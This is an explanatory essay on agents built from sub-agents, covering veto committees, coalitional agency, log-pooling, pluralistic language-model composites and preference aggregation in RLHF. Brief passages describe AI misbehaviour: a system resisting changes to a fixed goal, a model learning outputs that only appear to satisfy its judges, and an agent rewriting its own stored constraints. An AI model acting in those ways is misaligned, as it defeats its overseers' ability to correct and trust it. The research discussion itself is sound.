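| Delay | 7 | 4 |
| Even | 6 | 6 |
| Share | 8 | 5 |

The controller will move from Delay to Share, which is better for both parties. It won't move from Delay to Even, because the farmer would lose a point, or from Even to Share, because the salmon would. Every change it accepts helps at least one party and harms neither, so it can never return to a plan it has left. Yet no utility function describes its choices. A utility function would have to rate two plans equally if the controller refused to move between them in either direction. Delay would then equal Even, and Even would equal Share, so Delay would equal Share, although both parties prefer Share. Preferences that leave some pairs of plans unranked are called incomplete.

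John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, once argued from such cases that consistent behaviour doesn't require a single utility function. A committee whose members have vetoes is also consistent, and it can reproduce any consistent set of preferences over finitely many options. Each option gets one score per member, and the committee accepts a change only if no score falls. His main example was a financial market. Two markets with the same prices can behave differently if different traders hold the wealth, and the traders will never agree unanimously to redistribute it. A dam controller with voting budgets would have a similar hidden state, because its gate movements at a given water level could depend on who had votes left.

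Readers objected that this argument depends mostly on the vetoes. If members could combine their wishes in any way, some set of sub-agents could reproduce almost any behaviour, and calling a system a committee would explain very little. The objection is a good one for composite agents, because the members in Wentworth's construction are only coordinates. An observer could correctly describe the controller as a committee of two without learning whether either member represents the salmon.

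### Trading away the vetoes

Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and a colleague argue that members with vetoes can gain by signing a contract that turns them into a single utility maximiser.

Suppose that over a hundred summers the controller gets 20 chances to move from Delay to Even and 50 chances to move from Even to Share. With vetoes, it refuses all 70. If both sides gave up their vetoes, the farmer would lose 1 point 20 times and gain 2 points 50 times, a net gain of 80. The salmon would gain 2 points 20 times and lose 1 point 50 times, a net loss of 10, so their sub-agent wouldn't agree to give up its veto.

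The contract therefore has the farmer give up his veto for certain, while a single draw removes the salmon's veto with a probability of 40%. On average, 20 summers then move from Delay to Even and 20 from Even to Share. The net effect is 20 fewer Delay summers and 20 more Share summers, and each side expects to gain 20 points. If the draw removes the salmon's veto, the controller ranks Share above Even and Even above Delay. If it doesn't, the controller treats Share and Even as equal and Delay as worse. Either way, a utility function describes the controller. Similar contracts are available whenever one plan is better than another and the members can't agree how a third compares with either, so the members stop bargaining only when a utility function describes the controller.

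Wentworth and his co-author list several gaps in the argument. The members ignore the future when they veto a change but plan for it when they sign the contract. They must also share the same expectations. If the biologists expected only 5 chances to leave Delay, they would see the 40% draw as a loss of 10 points. Critics add that the losses come from vetoing each change separately, not from incomplete preferences themselves. An agent that compares whole courses of action in advance can avoid any course it considers worse than another while leaving some options unranked.

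The contract would also be hard to keep, because one side will want the old vetoes back whichever way the draw goes. If the draw removes the salmon's veto, the salmon expect to end up 10 points worse off than with no contract. If the veto stays, the farmer expects to end up 20 points worse off. A contract with a new 40% draw at each opportunity would be easier to keep, since both sides would still expect to gain from future summers.

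The merger also removes a protection that the expected scores don't reflect. Under the veto, no change could leave the salmon worse off than under the current plan. A merged controller has a single ranking of plans and will adopt any new plan that ranks high enough, even one that leaves the salmon worse off.

### Parts and wholes of the same kind

Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, wants a more general theory of agents made of agents, which he calls hierarchical agency. It would apply wherever it helps to treat at least two layers as having beliefs and goals, such as a company and its departments. Above all, he wants the theory to describe the whole and its parts as the same kind of mathematical object. A theory that described employees as agents but their company as a contract would fail because it could not also treat the company as part of a larger agent.

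Existing theories meet this requirement only in part. Game theory usually puts all the players on one level. The economic theory of mechanism design covers both the players and the rules that combine their choices, but treats them as different kinds of thing. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, comes closer because it represents both beliefs and goals as predictions, which an agent can make true by acting. But it barely addresses how goals inside one agent might bargain or compete.

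A dam controller that adds up scores passes Kulveit's test in a limited way, since the weighted sum is itself a utility function. One that uses a Borda count fails, because its choice between Irrigate and Share can depend on which other plans are available. Kulveit also wants to describe how the layers treat each other. A company may want its employees to be more loyal, and a person may suppress some motives or treat them in what Kulveit would call a kind way. Nobody has produced a theory of this yet, but one could distinguish a controller that serves the salmon from one that tries to make the salmon's sub-agent easier to satisfy.

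*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives a precise test for the narrower question of whether a group acts like one agent. A group counts as a collective agent if treating it as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. The test compares a detailed model of the members with a simpler model in which the group is a single agent. The simpler model must give the right results both in ordinary conditions and after somebody intervenes on the members. Any behaviour is rational for an agent that doesn't care what happens, so the paper also defines a non-trivial agent, whose behaviour must change with its circumstances.

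Their first example is a learning program with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic tries to predict rewards accurately, and the actor tries to get high predictions from the critic. Neither part maximises the actual reward, but together they behave like an agent that does.

They then simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

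aq − bq² − dQ²

where q is the country's own pollution, Q is the world total, and a, b and d differ between citizens. The researchers changed individual citizens' appetite for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and tested whether a model with one utility function per country could predict the new levels. They compared its errors with those of a baseline that always predicted the original levels.

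| Voting rule | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The first rule belongs to the family of payment schemes that includes the pivot rule. A country behaved almost exactly like one agent under this rule and under median voting, but not when a randomly chosen citizen decided. Some of the error in modeling that last country as one agent is unavoidable, since no model can predict a random draw. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept.

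Passing the test doesn't make an arrangement fair or stable. A country ruled permanently by one citizen would pass perfectly, because that citizen's utility function would predict everything the country did. A dam controller that obeyed only the farmer would be just as unified, even though the salmon would have no influence on its decisions.

### A coalition that keeps its parts

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, doubts that members should merge into one utility function. Suppose Alice and Bob each value every extra slice of cake as much as the last. If they build an agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, it gives all the cake to whichever of them has the larger weight. With equal weights, it is indifferent to who gets the cake, so even a tiny bribe could decide the outcome. They could toss a coin for the larger weight, but the loser would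 have a strong reason to back out. And if they later wanted the agent to value fairness between them, no choice of weights would make it do so.

This example depends on the unusual assumption that every slice is worth the same. If each slice is worth less than the one before, as is more likely, maximising a weighted sum divides the cake. Even if the slices are equally valuable, Alice might accept an agent that fed whichever of them was cheaper to feed, because she would expect more cake overall. Ngo replies that both of them would then have a reason to lie about how much they cost to feed, and that either would have a reason to leave on learning that the other would get all the cake. His case is therefore strongest where members can hide information or break promises. Another critic points out that any Pareto-optimal deal maximises some weighted sum, so a coalition that does anything else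 could make one member better off without making another worse off. That criticism is correct if the members can foresee every choice they'll face, which Ngo thinks is unrealistic.

He proposes that members bargain over a procedure for making decisions instead. An ideal procedure would give nobody a reason to cheat, like the rule for dividing a cake in which one person cuts and the other chooses. He calls the result coalitional agency, and sketches a different procedure for each part of a decision:

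- For beliefs, sub-agents trade in a prediction market, and the prices serve as the whole agent's probabilities. A sub-agent that spots a mistake can profit by correcting it.
- For actions, sub-agents bid for the right to carry out a plan, and the winner receives the reward it earns. A sensible bidder never offers more than it expects to get back. An auction suits actions because a plan usually fails unless one sub-agent controls all its steps.
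- For values, sub-agents vote. No later observation can show which values were right, so a market would have nothing to pay out on.

The voting rule he favours draws one ballot at random. If the original three parties all vote for their favourite plans, the farmer gets 8.67 points on average and the salmon get 2.67. If the farmer and the salmon both switch their votes to Share, the farmer's average stays at 8.67 and the salmon's rises to 3.67. The rule gives pairs of members a reason to look for compromises like this one. But it also lets a member gain by starting with an extreme demand and asking for concessions in return for dropping it. Without such compromises, drawing a ballot at random is the random dictatorship that Jørgensen and colleagues found hardest to model as one agent.

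Separating beliefs from values could protect the salmon, because guardians who predicted rainfall badly would lose money in the market but keep their votes. That protection disappears if the market and the auction use the same currency, since a sub-agent with poor forecasts would have less to spend on controlling the gates.

Some readers thought the construction unnecessary because an ordinary agent could choose to consult others and act as their coalition would want. Ngo compares this to removing companies from economics on the grounds that individuals could sign separate contracts with one another. A company's personnel policy covers all its staff at once, and people fight over the policy itself, which is hard to see if one studies each contract alone. The analogy supports using coalitions as a unit of analysis, but it doesn't show that an agent has to contain one. The difference matters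 in practice to the represented beings, because an agent that chooses to heed the salmon can also choose to stop, while a composite agent would need somebody to change its design.

### Pooling probabilities

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) gives a mathematical account of when members benefit from forming one agent. It represents each member i by a probability distribution Pᵢ over a finite set of outcomes. The probabilities express goals as well as predictions, as in active inference, so a hungry agent gives a high probability to outcomes in which it eats. The utility of outcome o to member i is log Pᵢ(o). This choice is motivated by language models, which are trained to give a high log-probability to the text that actually comes next.

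Logarithmic pooling multiplies the members' probabilities, each raised to the power of that member's weight, and divides by a constant Z so that the results add up to 1:

P(o) = (1/Z) Πᵢ Pᵢ(o)^βᵢ

Logarithmic pooling takes a weighted average of the members' log-utilities, with weights βᵢ that add up to 1, and converts it back into probabilities. Linear pooling takes the weighted average of the probabilities themselves.

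A member's welfare gain is its expected utility under the pool minus its expected utility under its own distribution:

Δᵢ = Σₒ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) − Σₒ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o)

A member is compositional if its gain from joining, Δᵢ, is at least zero. The group is strictly unanimous if every member's gain is positive.

The paper's proof contains a recipe for building such a group, which we can apply to the dam. Both members strongly favour Share, and each has a different second choice:

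| Outcome | Farmer | Salmon | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.978 | 0.899 |
| Irrigate | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.0505 |
| Even | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.011 | 0.0505 |

With equal weights, the logarithmic pool first gives Irrigate and Even √(0.1 × 0.001) = 0.01 each, and Share 0.899. Dividing by their total, 0.919, gives the probabilities in the table. With natural logarithms, the farmer's expected utility rises from −0.333 to −0.204, a gain of about 0.13, and the salmon gain the same. Each member has nearly ruled out the other's second choice, so the pool puts most of its probability on Share, which they both like. Under the linear pool, each of them loses about 0.23.

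Lee and colleagues prove several general results about these gains:

- With only two outcomes, two members with different distributions can't both avoid a loss. The pool's probability always falls between theirs, which hurts at least one of them. If one gives Irrigate 90% and the other gives it 10%, an equal pool gives it 50% and both lose 0.88.
- With three or more outcomes, strictly unanimous groups of any size exist under logarithmic pooling.
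- Under linear pooling, no member can gain unless another loses, however many outcomes there are. Linear pooling amounts to picking a member at random and letting it decide.
- Some sets of members are incompatible under logarithmic pooling, whatever positive weights they use.

These results don't show that a farmer would want to stay, because the comparison is with a farmer who picks plans at random from his own distribution, including the one he likes least. If he chose Share every time, his expected utility would be −0.106, which is better than the pool gives him. No pool can beat always getting one's favourite outcome, so all the gains come from making the members' choices less random. In a real dispute, the farmer would compare the pool with his disagreement point, which is what he would get if no agreement were reached.

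Two further theorems concern the parts of a sub-agent. First, if the designers split a sub-agent into parts that pool back to the original, and divide its weight among them, the whole agent's behaviour doesn't change. Splitting the salmon's sub-agent this way into a spring run and an autumn run would therefore give the salmon no extra influence. Second, even when a sub-agent gains from joining the pool, its parts may lose. A sub-agent for all the valley's farmers could benefit while the orchard growers among them did worse.

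### Learning and self-modification

Small amounts of learning shouldn't break up a strictly unanimous group, because the members' gains change continuously with the probabilities and so stay positive after a slight enough change. There is no such guarantee for large changes, and even small ones carry a less obvious risk. If developers increase one member's weight but keep the whole agent's behaviour almost the same, either members that pull the other way must gain weight or others that pull the same way must lose it. Lee and colleagues offer this as an explanation of the "Waluigi effect", in which training a chatbot to be helpful can make a hostile character easier to bring out. Their theorem is about components of a probability model, and they don't claim to have found such characters inside a real model. In the dam example, an operator could announce a higher weight for the salmon and change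 almost nothing in the river.

Training could also remove a veto without any member's consent. *Why Not Subagents?* points out that a designer or a training process can take the place of the contract by selecting preferences that perform better overall. If developers reward the controller for its total score, training tends to weaken any veto that lowers that score.

Learning changes concepts as well as weights. Ngo gives the example of a medieval believer who mainly wants to get his soul into heaven, then comes to think that souls don't exist. He has to drop the goal or find a reasonable replacement. A salmon sub-agent built to protect the spring run would face the same problem if biologists stopped treating that run as a separate population, and the controller's other sub-agents would have a stake in which replacement it chose.

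Ngo hopes that a coalition could survive such changes because its early members would secure their influence before others became more capable. He admits it is unclear what would make a later version of the agent keep this bargain. That version will know more, and may find that a promise made in ignorance is hard to keep. It might keep the promise anyway, because an agent that breaks its predecessor's promises can expect its successor to break the ones it makes. Ngo also expects old promises to become easier to keep as an agent becomes richer and more capable. That may be true of many promises, but one about river water could become harder to keep with every dry year.

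The dam's operator could protect the salmon without relying on the controller to keep its earlier commitments, by storing the weights and the minimum flow outside the part of the program that learns and requiring the guardians' consent to any change. If an agent could rewrite those stored values too, they would constrain it only as long as someone else could still close the gates by hand.

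## What have composites of language models shown?

A sub-agent can also be a language model that writes comments, argues or judges drafts. Since 2024, researchers have built composites of such models, usually with another language model as the arbiter. Most of these systems answer questions rather than control something like a dam, and their builders have mainly measured how many points of view appear in the answers.

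### Modular Pluralism

Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, built the system that later work uses as its point of comparison. They took a small language model, Mistral-7B, and trained six copies of it on different collections of text: news and social media posts from the left, the centre and the right of politics. Each copy is a "community model". When a user asks a question, every community model writes a comment, and a main language model uses the comments in one of three ways:

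- It summarises them all in one answer that should cover the range of reasonable views.
- It picks the comment that best fits a value or group the user has named, and bases its answer on that.
- It works out how likely each possible answer would be after reading each comment separately, then takes a weighted average.

The third way is linear pooling, which weights each community by its share of the population. Suppose a town is 20% farmers and 80% townspeople, and the question is whether to restrict watering. If the main model gives "yes" a probability of 10% after the farmers' comment and 60% after the townspeople's, the combined probability is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 50%.

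The team tested the system with six main models, including ChatGPT and several versions of Meta's Llama. They compared it with the main model alone, the main model told to reflect diverse values, and a version that consulted only the most suitable community model. To test the summaries, they used situations that come with a list of relevant values, and a second program checked how many of those values each answer reflected. The community models raised this coverage by an average of 68.5%, a relative gain from a low starting point. With the six default community models, answers covered about 15% of the listed values when Llama 2 (13B) wrote the summary and 29% when ChatGPT did.

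In the selection test, the main model had to judge whether a given value supports an action, opposes it or could do either. ChatGPT's accuracy was 60% alone, 66% with the instruction and 73% with the community models. To test the weighted average, the team measured the distance between the system's distribution of answers and those in opinion surveys from different countries, with zero meaning an exact match. ChatGPT's average distance fell from 0.435 to 0.316. The improvement across models was largest for the United States and smallest for Nigeria, as one would expect from community models trained mostly on American text.

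That kind of gap should be easy to repair in a composite, because its designers can add a sub-agent without retraining the rest. Feng and colleagues tested this by training one extra model on descriptions of Asian cultures and another on descriptions of African cultures, and adding each separately. The Asian model reduced the composite's distance from survey answers in Japan and India by an average of 5.2%, and the African model reduced it by 6.7% for Nigeria and Kenya. Results for unrelated countries stayed about the same. These gains are modest, but they are direct evidence that adding a model for a missing community can improve how the composite represents that community, with little effect on the others.

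The arbiter was less reliable. Only 51.2% of the community models' comments were reflected in even one sentence of the final answer, and about a third of the sentences in the answers didn't follow from any comment. Comments from the social media models were reflected more often than those from the news models (57.7% against 44.7%), possibly because they were more unusual. Unlike an arbiter that adds up scores, which includes every score in the total, an arbiter that writes a summary can leave out a sub-agent's whole contribution, and nobody can look up the weight that contribution received.

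The community models might also misrepresent their communities. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) calls it "a strong and difficult-to-test assumption" that each model represents its population well. People who post about politics on social media are not a random sample of those who share their politics.

### Personas and steered values

Two later systems dropped the community models. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes EthosAgents, in which a language model invents six personas for each question. Each persona has a name, a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a stakeholder role. One is a "Public Health Steward" who speaks for public health systems and wants to reduce harm to the population. Another model then writes a comment from each persona's point of view.

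VISPA, the system that Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) present in *VISPA*, uses a fixed list of 31 values, such as tradition, fairness and karma. A program selects the six most relevant to the question. For each of them, the system changes the internal state of a language model while it writes:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the text so far at one layer of the network, v is a direction in which those numbers tend to move when text expresses the value, and λ sets how strongly h is pushed in that direction. This produces six comments, each steered towards one value, for the main model to combine.

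Both teams used VITAL, a collection of health questions on which people hold conflicting values. The table gives the percentage of listed values that the answers covered.

| Main model | Alone | Modular Pluralism | EthosAgents | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 20.8 | 15.4 | 23.1 | 35.9 |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 19.4 | 14.8 | 22.3 | 35.3 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 18.9 | 24.5 | 25.4 | 30.7 |
| Gemma (7B) | 38.6 | 22.2 | 30.2 | 43.8 |
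| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 32.4 | 22.3 | 44.3 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | 31.3 | 25.1 | 42.7 | 37.9 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 34.9 |

Modular Pluralism did worse than the main model alone in six of the seven cases. Models trained on political news apparently had little to add about medicine, and their comments may have displaced what the main model would have written on its own. EthosAgents beat the main model alone in five cases, and VISPA did so in all seven. On the general questions from the original Modular Pluralism tests, with Llama 2 (13B), EthosAgents and VISPA both covered about 30% of the values, compared with 22% for Modular Pluralism.

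It is less clear whether these gains come from having several sub-agents. With Qwen2.5 (7B), a single persona raised coverage from 32.4% to 38.0%, nearly half the gain from all six personas. One persona can't represent a disagreement, so much of the benefit must come from something else, such as the extra text the main model received. Choosing the right values also mattered little for coverage in VISPA. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the six most relevant values with six random ones, coverage fell only from 35.9% to 34.0% with Llama 2 (7B) and rose slightly with Qwen2.5 (7B). Choosing relevant values had more effect on how closely the system matched the distribution of people's answers.

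Zheng and colleagues also asked two postgraduate volunteers to compare answers to 100 questions. The volunteers found VISPA's answer more pluralistic than Modular Pluralism's 65% of the time and less so 34% of the time. Against EthosAgents, VISPA won 55% of the comparisons, lost 15% and tied the rest. The two raters in the corresponding test of EthosAgents were co-authors of the paper.

The newer systems also represent something different. A community model stands for a group of people, however imperfectly. An EthosAgents persona stands for an invented stakeholder, and VISPA's sub-agents stand for values. Nothing can go well or badly for "tradition", so VISPA is closer to a moral parliament than to a composite agent for beings with conflicting interests.

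A language model may not need sub-agents to voice many views. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained single models to do it. They rewarded answers for matching more of the perspectives on a reference list and for not repeating themselves. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 27.2 on their coverage test when they simply asked it for diverse perspectives, and 46.7 after training. The trained model did 19.1% better than a modular system in the style of Feng and colleagues, which has to run several models for every question. Some of the gain may be skill at this kind of test, because the reward and the test both measure how well answers match a list. However, the trained model also did well on a benchmark from outside its training data.

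Most of the main models in these comparisons were small or already old by 2026. A current model might cover far more values on its own, in which case the sub-agents would add less.

### KITA AI and the value of not agreeing

*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reports disagreements policymakers need to know about, which a summary can hide. "Kita" is the Indonesian word for a "we" that includes the listener. The team designed the system around needs that United Nations stakeholders had described.

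It has three main parts. An agent builder reads a policy scenario and lists stakeholders, each with a demographic identity and a value system. The user can specify these or let a language model propose them. A debate engine then makes the agents argue under formal rules. Each agent must set out the structure of its argument, an objection must quote the claim it attacks, and an objection that nobody answers counts as conceded. The engine records the debate as a network of claims and objections and uses it to determine which proposals survive. Finally, one or more report engines assess every proposal by a chosen standard, such as a philosophical tradition or the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. One optional part searches the web for background, and another simulates a policy's effects.

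If the agents don't converge, the report records the disagreement and the reasons for each position. KITA AI therefore lacks the arbiter that a composite agent needs, and leaves the decision to people. That is sensible for legislation, which can wait. It wouldn't be enough for a dam controller, because leaving the gates unchanged also determines who gets the water.

The team ran the system in three modes. The default mode generates and analyses proposals for a scenario. In "backtesting", the system tries to reproduce the outcome of a past policy debate, searching only web pages from before the debate ended. But the language model may have learned the real outcome in training, so a third mode changes the facts of the old scenario and checks whether the proposals change with them. The last two modes are good tests, but the paper gives no figures for how often the system passed them. It also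 warns that the agents carry the biases of the underlying models, and that nobody should treat a simulated debate as a public consultation.

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues point out that no later stage can add a stakeholder who was left off the initial list. When a language model draws up that list, it determines who has standing, and for the dam it could easily list a farmer, a mayor and a hotel owner but no salmon. The debate rules treat an unanswered objection as conceded, so an agent might win just by raising more objections than the others can answer.

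### When groups of models judge differently from their members

Debate can also change what the agents conclude. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) compared the moral judgements of single language models with those of groups made of two or three copies of the same model. The study used six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. A single model read a dilemma and rated the harmful choice from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In a group, the copies discussed the dilemma for six rounds with instructions to seek a consensus, and then each gave a private rating.

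Some of the dilemmas were personal, meaning that someone must harm a person directly, for example by pushing one man to his death to save five. Others were impersonal, such as flipping a switch that has the same result. In the personal dilemmas, groups found the harm more acceptable than single models did, with about 1.8 times the odds of giving a rating above any particular point on the scale. This factor was about 5 for Gemma 3, 3.4 for Qwen3 and about 1.8 for GPT-4.1, though GPT-4.1's shift was statistically significant only in groups of three. In the impersonal dilemmas, the ratings didn't change significantly.

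One of the recorded discussions shows how a shift in ratings can build up. In the scenario, an enemy doctor will kill both of a parent's children unless the parent hands one over. The first copy rates handing over a child at 2. The second praises its reasoning, adds that the parent is acting under duress, and rates it 3. The first then moves to 4. The second adds a point about "moral resilience" and moves to 5, and both stay there. Neither argues for a lower rating. Averaging independent ratings would not have produced this climb.

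Human groups show a similar shift, and recent research attributes it to paying more attention to consequences. The cause in language models is uncertain. Keshmirian and colleagues report that groups became more impartial between people when results from all six models were pooled, but their separate estimates show no significant increase for any model and a significant decrease for three. Groups of five of the six models became more willing to endorse harming someone as a means to a good end. Llama 3.3 groups also became more accepting of choices with the worst overall outcome, which looks more like a general drift towards approving actions than better reasoning about consequences. But such a drift should also have appeared in the impersonal dilemmas, and it did not.

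In a composite agent, the salmon's sub-agent might enter a discussion with a good case and be persuaded that the fish should give way to the greater good. The experiment doesn't show that this would happen, because its agents were identical copies that represented nobody. The researchers acknowledge that assigning positions to the agents might weaken or strengthen the shift, and they suggest adding a dissenting voice to such groups. Testing each sub-agent alone would not reveal a shift that appears only in discussion.

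### Voting without discussion

The designers could avoid the problem by not letting the sub-agents talk to one another. One such design has been proposed, but without test results. An intake program reduces the user's request to a neutral specification, removing its tone and history. Several delegates, with roles such as safety, law and ethics, then suggest options. They receive the specification but not the original request or one another's reasoning. A voting rule picks the option with the least overall objection. This rule is meant to stop a majority from getting its way when that would seriously harm a minority. A last program then writes the answer.

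Whether the rule does this depends on how it measures objection. Suppose each party in the dam example objects to a plan by as many points as the plan falls short of its favourite:

| Plan | Farmer | Townsperson | Salmon | Total objection | Largest objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigate | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Share | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Even | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |

A rule that minimises the total objection chooses Irrigate. It always makes the same choice as adding up the original scores, because each party's objection is a fixed number minus its score. A rule that minimises the largest single objection chooses Share, which does protect the salmon from the heaviest loss. A designer who promises "least objection" therefore has to say which rule they mean.

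Keeping the delegates apart should prevent the kind of escalation that occurred in the discussion about the parent. But if they all run on one language model, they aren't independent, because they would still share its errors. Separated delegates also can't find a compromise together, such as watering the fields at night, when less water evaporates. And they depend entirely on the intake program. If the specification mentions the harvest but not the river, no delegate will have the information it needs to object.

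### Agents that judge in pairs

Parshall (2026) proposes using the sub-agents to train a model instead of consulting them on every question. In Bilateral Constitutional AI, as the method is called, each agent represents a real person, who calibrates it by comparing pairs of outputs and can withdraw it at any time. During training, the model produces an output and two agents judge it. The developers update the model only if the update makes neither agent worse off. If the agents disagree, the model can receive feedback about which one disliked the output and try again, for two or three rounds.

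The aim is to make an AI's values easier to correct. A system with a fixed goal has a reason to resist any change to that goal, because it would then be less likely to achieve the original one. Parshall would fix only two commitments: to find a way between competing human perspectives, and to protect the process, so that no participant can remove another. All other values would come from the agents' judgements and change as people's views do. Parshall expects a more capable model to be better at finding acceptable outcomes, rather than better at resisting correction, as it would be if its values were fixed.

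That expectation is untested. Parshall, who wrote the proposal with Anthropic's model Claude, lists four experiments but reports no results. He also admits that he has no solution to a serious problem. A model that learns to satisfy two very different judges could learn to produce outputs that only seem to satisfy both while steering towards something else. Comparing many such pairs might reveal a consistent bias, but nobody knows whether such checks would still work on a more capable model.

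The dam example shows another weakness of the pairwise test. Suppose an update would move the controller from Share to Irrigate. If the farmer's and the townsperson's agents happen to judge it, both gain and the update goes through, although the salmon lose 4 points. Reversing it would make both the farmer and the townsperson worse off. With one agent for each party, every pair includes at least one of them, so no later update could restore the salmon's water. The rule against removing participants would keep the salmon's agent in the system but wouldn't protect the fish. Requiring every affected agent to approve each update would prevent this, but it would also give each of them a veto and could leave the controller stuck with whatever it did first.

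### Voicing a view and serving an interest

The tests of Modular Pluralism and its successors give fairly good evidence that some composites mention more values, or match the spread of survey answers more closely, than the same main model does alone. They give much less evidence about whether this makes anyone better off.

Coverage is a weak measure of influence. One test question asks about destroying an oil rig to save 100 babies from dying of cancer, and its list of relevant values includes the protection of life, property rights, environmental protection and the rule of law. An answer could reflect all four and get full marks whether it recommended destroying the rig or leaving it alone. Similarly, a dam controller could write sympathetically about the salmon and still open the irrigation gates. The lists also don't come directly from real communities. According to Fu and colleagues,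 a machine generated the perspectives in the dataset behind their tests, and people then reviewed them.

Matching survey answers comes closer to representation because real people gave those answers, but the surveys record opinions, not interests. A model can also match a population's answers on average while getting most individuals wrong.

Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) reviewed work on pluralistic AI in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* and found that most of it relies on automated scores or expert annotation instead of the experience of users and communities. Their examples include Modular Pluralism, EthosAgents and VISPA. None of these three systems was evaluated by asking the communities in question whether an answer had served them, or by measuring what happened to anyone who followed it. The builders of the food-donation system in Pittsburgh went further by using past records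 to check which organisations would have received the food.

The difference will matter more as agents start to negotiate for particular people. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) use the term "AI-delegated deliberation" for systems in which AI agents deliberate on behalf of human users. Such an agent could state its user's view perfectly and then concede too much to reach a consensus. It would get a perfect score on a test that counted the views in the transcript, and its user would learn of the concession only from the decision.

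## Is a composite agent safer or fairer than one that learns a single set of values?

One company could build the dam controller from three sub-agents and add up their scores, while another could train a single agent to maximise the same total. Both controllers would choose Irrigate, which gives the salmon 1 point.

### When both designs make the same choices

Apart from ties and mistakes in learning, the two designs choose the same actions if every sub-agent uses the same forecasts, the weights stay fixed and the arbiter takes a weighted sum, because the sub-agents' weighted Q-values then add up to the single agent's. Having sub-agents therefore doesn't in itself make a system fairer or safer. A composite's advantages have to come either from what people can do with its parts, such as inspecting them, repairing them and holding someone responsible for them, or from dropping one of the three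 assumptions.

Using a rule other than a weighted sum requires more evidence than people's comparisons provide. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum (plus a constant) gives the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits those comparisons. Comparisons can show how much better Even is than Share for the salmon, but not how well off the salmon are. Adding 10 to all the salmon's scores would leave every comparison unchanged but would change what maximin and the Nash product choose. A designer who wants to use either rule must separately find out what a score of zero means for the salmon.

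### What pooled feedback hides

The equivalence assumes that the rival company knows all three columns. Developers of monolithic agents usually have only comparisons from many people, and they fit one reward model to all of them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Its developers ask customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose that 80 of 100 customers are well off and would each lose 1 point by seeing it, while the other 20 would each gain 20. Showing the information would add 320 points in total, but 80% of the comparisons go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

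The fitted reward model doesn't record that there were two groups. According to *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), disagreement only shrinks the margin between two answers. Under the standard model, a 55–45 split produces a margin of ln(55/45) ≈ 0.2, whether all 100 people were nearly indifferent or two camps felt strongly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a common refinement that gives each rater a single number for how closely their choices follow the shared reward. This doesn't solve the problem, because a rater who consistently prefers the opposite would look like one who answers at random.

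Pooling can also favour an option that nobody cares much about. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader, who rate summaries as follows:

| Reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average but win about 50.3% of comparisons against each of the others, so the pooled model ranks them first. The team found a similar result using a survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. The pooled method's top answer was only the second or third choice among Republicans, among Democrats and among everyone else. A modest change in how often each answer appeared in the comparisons changed the winner, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

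In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the pooled reward model as the utility function of a "mythical user". They measure the harm by dividing the best achievable average utility by the average that a method actually achieves. If each person gives only one comparison, then for every method there is some population on which this ratio is at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

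where β measures how reliably people choose what is better for them. At β = 5, someone picks the best possible option over the worst 99.3% of the time, and the ratio is about 2.5. Even an ideal method would then achieve only 40% of the possible average in the worst case. When β is large, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad, and it can be far worse when developers also keep the model close to its starting point, as they usually do. These are worst cases, not estimates for a typical chatbot. A rival training method based on the maximal lottery matches the best possible bound without any sub-agents, so some of the damage comes from the RLHF formula and not from pooling.

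In the controlled experiment by Gopinadh and colleagues, separating patterns of preference narrowed the gap between groups, but the 60 raters were simulated. The researchers programmed them in three equal groups that wanted concise, detailed or technical answers, and real people may not divide so neatly.

### One agent that is unsure of one set of values

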